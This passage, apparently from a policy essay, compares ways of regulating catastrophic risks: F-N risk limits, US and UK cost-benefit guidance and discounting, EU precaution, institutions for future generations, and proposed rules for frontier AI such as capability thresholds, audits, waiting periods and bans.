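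An F-N limit can reject one site and accept another with a higher expected death toll. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill exactly 50 people and has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening each year. The plant breaks the British limit, with an expected toll of 0.0125 deaths a year. A second plant could have accidents of every size up to 50 deaths, with frequencies exactly at the limit. It passes, but its expected toll is about 0.045 deaths a year, more than three times as high.

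The two kinds of limit lead to opposite decisions on the risky permit. At the most pessimistic estimate, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a global catastrophe, each person has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being killed. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 1 in 18,000 a year, which is within the tolerable band. At the most optimistic estimate, the risk to each person is broadly acceptable even if it all falls in a single year. But the permit would fail the extended British line at every estimate, because the chance of killing 5 billion people would have to be below 1 in 500 billion a year.

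Nobody could show that a new technology meets that standard. Regulators of ordinary plants can check their estimates against accidents and near misses, and revise their rules after a failure. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of serious core damage, such an accident should happen about once every 25 years. Regulators can't check their estimates for a global catastrophe in this way.

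F-N curves also capture little of what makes extinction different. On the British line, the permitted frequency for killing everyone alive is more than half the permitted frequency for killing 5 billion people. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the last deaths would want a far larger difference. The limits normally apply to each site separately, but humanity's chance of survival depends on the total risk from all sites and technologies.

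### American cost-benefit guidance

Where no fixed limit applies, American agencies compare costs and benefits. A 1993 executive order requires them to choose the approach with the highest net benefits unless a law requires a different one. Their detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003 and rewrote in 2023.

The rewritten version, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), recommended break-even analysis for catastrophes. An agency that doesn't know how much a regulation would lower the probability of an event can still calculate how large the reduction must be for the benefits to cover the costs. With American lives valued at $11 million each and a discount rate of 2%, the prevention programme breaks even if it lowers the probability by about 1 in 4,100, which is close to the result using Shulman and Thornley's less cautious figures.

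OMB called worst-case analysis "of limited use" because it leaves out how likely the other outcomes are. For regulations with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, it asked agencies for a full range of possible outcomes with their probabilities where feasible. If the science was too uncertain for that, agencies could present several scenarios without probabilities. OMB also suggested counting the value of waiting for better information when a harm would be irreversible.

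The 2023 version also gave more weight to the welfare of later generations. OMB noted that they cannot take part in decisions that affect them, and that some people think it wrong to discount their welfare. It set a discount rate of 2% for the first 30 years. The rate then declined to 1.1% by about 2170 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023, *OIRA Issues Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis*). OMB added that a higher rate would be the wrong way to account for risk in a policy that helps most in bad times, and gave pandemic preparedness as a possible example.

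According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, this guidance applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB withdrew it in February 2025. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 text, which uses discount rates of 3% and 7% and allows a lower rate as an additional test when a regulation affects later generations. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that, as a result, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to enter the restored rates by hand because the agency's software still used 2%.

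Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, had opposed much of the 2023 text. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025) argues that parts of it seemed designed to produce the results the administration wanted. She thinks guidance survives changes of government only if both parties see it as neutral. The quick reversal supports her point about durability, though it does not show which discount rate is right. She also stresses that officials must consider the law, fairness and practicality as well as the analysis when they make decisions.

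The 2025 order added a rule that an agency must identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and that the total extra cost of all new regulations finalised in fiscal year 2025 had to be "significantly less than zero". No framework in this field supports this rule. A budget for costs can stop wasteful regulation, but it ranks measures by cost and leaves out the lives they save. A biosafety regulation that cost $1 billion a year and brought $5 billion in benefits would need cost savings elsewhere before it could go ahead. The White House exempted regulations on military matters, national security and homeland security, and allowed waivers in emergencies, so the cap might not apply to some measures against catastrophes.

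### Making agencies look for extreme risks

Break-even analysis is useful only once somebody has noticed a danger. Phillips-Robins thinks the US government neglects extreme risks for several reasons, including people's tendency to ignore small probabilities and voters' failure to reward politicians for preventing distant disasters. To counter this neglect, he proposed three changes in 2022:

- an addition to Circular A-4 on how to analyse policies that affect catastrophic and existential risks
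- a set of non-binding principles, under which agencies would keep a register of such risks in their field
- an executive order requiring each relevant agency to publish a yearly plan, with experts' estimates of the risks and proposals to reduce them.

Under the principles, agencies should no longer dismiss a danger just because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off, as some do now. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed them to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. In 1983, for example, it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation.

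For cancer, American regulators have often treated a lifetime risk below 1 in a million as negligible. Under the most optimistic estimate, the permit would pass that test because each person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 1.8 million, but the expected number of deaths would still be 5,000. Phillips-Robins argues that an acceptable probability depends on what could happen. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be tolerable even if a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not.

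He would also require a convincing argument in words for any policy whose benefits depend on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. His reason is partly statistical. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. The less reliable an estimate is, the more weight officials should give to what similar policies usually achieve. In some models, the expected benefit even falls as the claimed benefit rises. This is a sensible check on speculative schemes, but it has less force against measures to prevent nuclear war, because existing arsenals could clearly kill enormous numbers of people.

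In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) also asked OMB for broader guidance that would extend the analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, including distant ones. Congress had already passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risk. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment, which covered AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Such an assessment can alert officials to a danger, but it doesn't determine how much they should spend on it.

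### Discounting in Britain's Green Book

The British Treasury's equivalent of Circular A-4 is the Green Book. In its 2022 edition, the standard discount rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years and then falls in steps to 1% for effects more than 300 years away. The table shows the present value of a benefit of 1 billion dollars or pounds that arrives in 100 years.

| Guidance | Value today |
|---|---|
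| US 2003 version, at 7% | $1.2 million |
| US 2003 version, at 3% | $52 million |
| US 2023 version | More than $138 million |
| Green Book, standard rate | £51 million |

The 3.5% discount rate has three parts: 2 percentage points because people expect to be richer, 0.5 for pure time preference, and 1 for the chance that a catastrophe or other large shock wipes out a policy's benefits. The Treasury meant that last point to cover much more than extinction. If it covered only extinction, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century, well above even the pessimistic estimates discussed earlier. Applying it to a programme that prevents catastrophes is awkward, because the programme's benefits would be discounted for the same danger it is supposed to reduce.

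The UK's Green Book and the US's Circular A-4 both rank policies by net benefit and support extra safety only when its benefits exceed its costs. For policies that affect only a country's own citizens, this comes close to the cost-benefit framework of Shulman and Thornley. Both governments also allow for legal and political considerations, so they may not choose the option with the highest net benefit.

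### Precaution in European law

Precaution has a firmer legal basis in European Union (EU) law. In December 1998, the EU's Council of ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk, and Pfizer, its manufacturer, sued. In 2002, the Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. It held that the precautionary principle allowed the Council to act before anyone had proved that the danger was real.

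The court also ruled that a ban cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, so the authorities need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. They may depart from their advisers' opinion, but must give reasons based on evidence of comparable quality. They cannot demand zero risk, since no product could meet that standard, and the ban must be proportionate to its aim.

This version of the precautionary principle avoids the objection that precaution forbids everything, because the authorities must have credible evidence of a danger before they act, and their response must be proportionate. If doubt remains after they produce that evidence, it counts against the manufacturer. Public officials choose the acceptable level of risk, and judges intervene only if the officials make a clear mistake.

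Under this approach, a regulator could probably refuse the risky permit if the 1 in 1,000 estimate came from a sound scientific assessment. Refusal would be harder to justify if the estimate were only an expert's guess about something that had never happened. Antibiotic resistance was already a familiar problem, and researchers could study how it spread. For an unprecedented danger, whether a court considers the risk uncertain or hypothetical may depend on how much weight it gives to models and laboratory tests.

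*Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) reports that the administration proposed in August 2026 to describe the worst-case projections in the latest National Climate Assessment as "implausible". Pacenza and colleagues see the proposal as part of a wider shift away from precaution. If officials adopt that description, agencies will have less reason to plan for those outcomes, whatever decision rule they use to compare the remaining ones.

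### Institutions for future generations

Some governments have created institutions to represent future generations. The best known is in Wales, where the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to set well-being goals and consider the long-term effects of their decisions. An independent commissioner advises these bodies and can review their conduct, but cannot veto a policy.

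Supporters of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act often cite the Welsh government's decision in 2019 to cancel a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The Future Generations Commissioner had opposed the road, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, said that its cost and its damage to the environment were each sufficient reason to reject it. The government might therefore have cancelled it without the Act. Courts have been reluctant to enforce the law. In 2019, a High Court judge refused to hear a case that used the Act to challenge a school closure, treating the Act's main duty as a broad aspiration.

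In September 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to take the interests of later generations into account. The declaration is not binding, and nobody has yet shown that it has changed a decision. The Assembly plans to review progress in 2028.

Both institutions reflect the contractualist idea that governments owe some care to future people. They require officials to consider these people but do not specify how much weight to give them, so officials have no rule for ranking options or deciding how much protection is enough. The evidence from Wales also concerns roads and public services, so it provides little evidence about whether a commissioner could persuade a government to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe.

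### Numerical limits and capability thresholds for AI

Rules for advanced AI are newer and change quickly. Some proposals copy the numerical limits used in industrial safety. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before building one. He was following the example of Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after physicists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. A regulator that used that figure as a limit would reject the risky permit under every estimate.

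Nobody can estimate the risk from AI well enough to compare it with such a limit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore suggested that companies first decide what level of risk is acceptable, then use it to set capability thresholds, which specify what a system must be able to do before extra safeguards become necessary. For example, it is easier to test whether a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon than to calculate the probability of an attack.

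Leading companies already use capability thresholds. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that can help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for models that can help with new kinds. In May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. This standard of evidence is precautionary, because doubt counts against releasing a model under the ordinary safeguards. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic again treated a model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

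A company that writes its own thresholds can change them. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A consequentialist could defend such an adjustment if the competitor had already created most of the danger. Someone who believes in a duty not to impose risks would object that a competitor's wrongdoing does not excuse one's own, just as an arms dealer is not excused because a rival would have made the sale.

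The EU has made the companies' approach more formal. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that sign must define levels of risk in advance, and may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. They must document their reasoning for the regulator, but they still choose much of the standard for acceptable risk themselves. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Under its timetable, the European Commission could fine providers from August 2026.

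### Audits, waiting periods and bans

In the United States, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These rules set procedures, so their effect on safety will depend on what the auditors must check and what happens when a company fails.

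Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules in their favour.

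A short wait is easier to justify than a ban, because it gives up much less. Delaying the risky permit by 90 days would cost about $16 billion at a discount rate of 7%. With American lives valued at $7 million each, the delay is worthwhile if testing during that time lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 78,000. The calculation assumes officials would act on the test results. If the delay ended after 90 days regardless of the results, it would achieve much less.

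Others want to prohibit the most powerful systems. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement combines a strong precautionary principle with a requirement for democratic consent, and it puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build the technology. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law.

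The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Closest framework | Trigger | Stopping point | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk limit | Risk threshold | A plan to build superintelligence | Estimated risk falls below the limit | Developers show that the risk is low |
| Company thresholds | Precaution | Tests find, or cannot rule out, a dangerous capability | Safeguards meet the company's standard | Companies satisfy themselves |
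| EU code | Precaution and risk thresholds | Computing power or capability | The company judges the remaining risk acceptable | Companies justify their judgement to the regulator |
| White House accord | Procedural precaution | Signing the accord | Teams, auditors and controls are in place | Companies show auditors their controls |
| Amodei's plan | Precaution and learning before acting | Training or using a much stronger model | Testing and the waiting period end | Developers assess risks, and the government decides whether to block |
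| Ban until safety is shown | Strong precaution and consent | Work on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Developers convince scientists and the public |

Most of these rules determine when a developer must stop or add safeguards, regardless of how large the gains from continuing would be. None ranks all the options by their total harms and benefits. That makes the rules easier to apply when nobody has reliable probabilities, but it also makes it harder to see what society gives up. A ban could lead to deaths if a safe system would have cured diseases, and a weak threshold could allow a catastrophe in exchange for small gains.

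Requiring scientific consensus would block the risky permit for as long as expert estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. If refusal is safe, this is a cautious choice with known losses. The losses are much harder to estimate if other countries go ahead with fewer safeguards, or if the technology is the best defence against another threat. Supporters of a ban therefore need a plan for enforcing it abroad, and companies that justify continuing by citing foreign competition need to show that their own work lowers the total risk.
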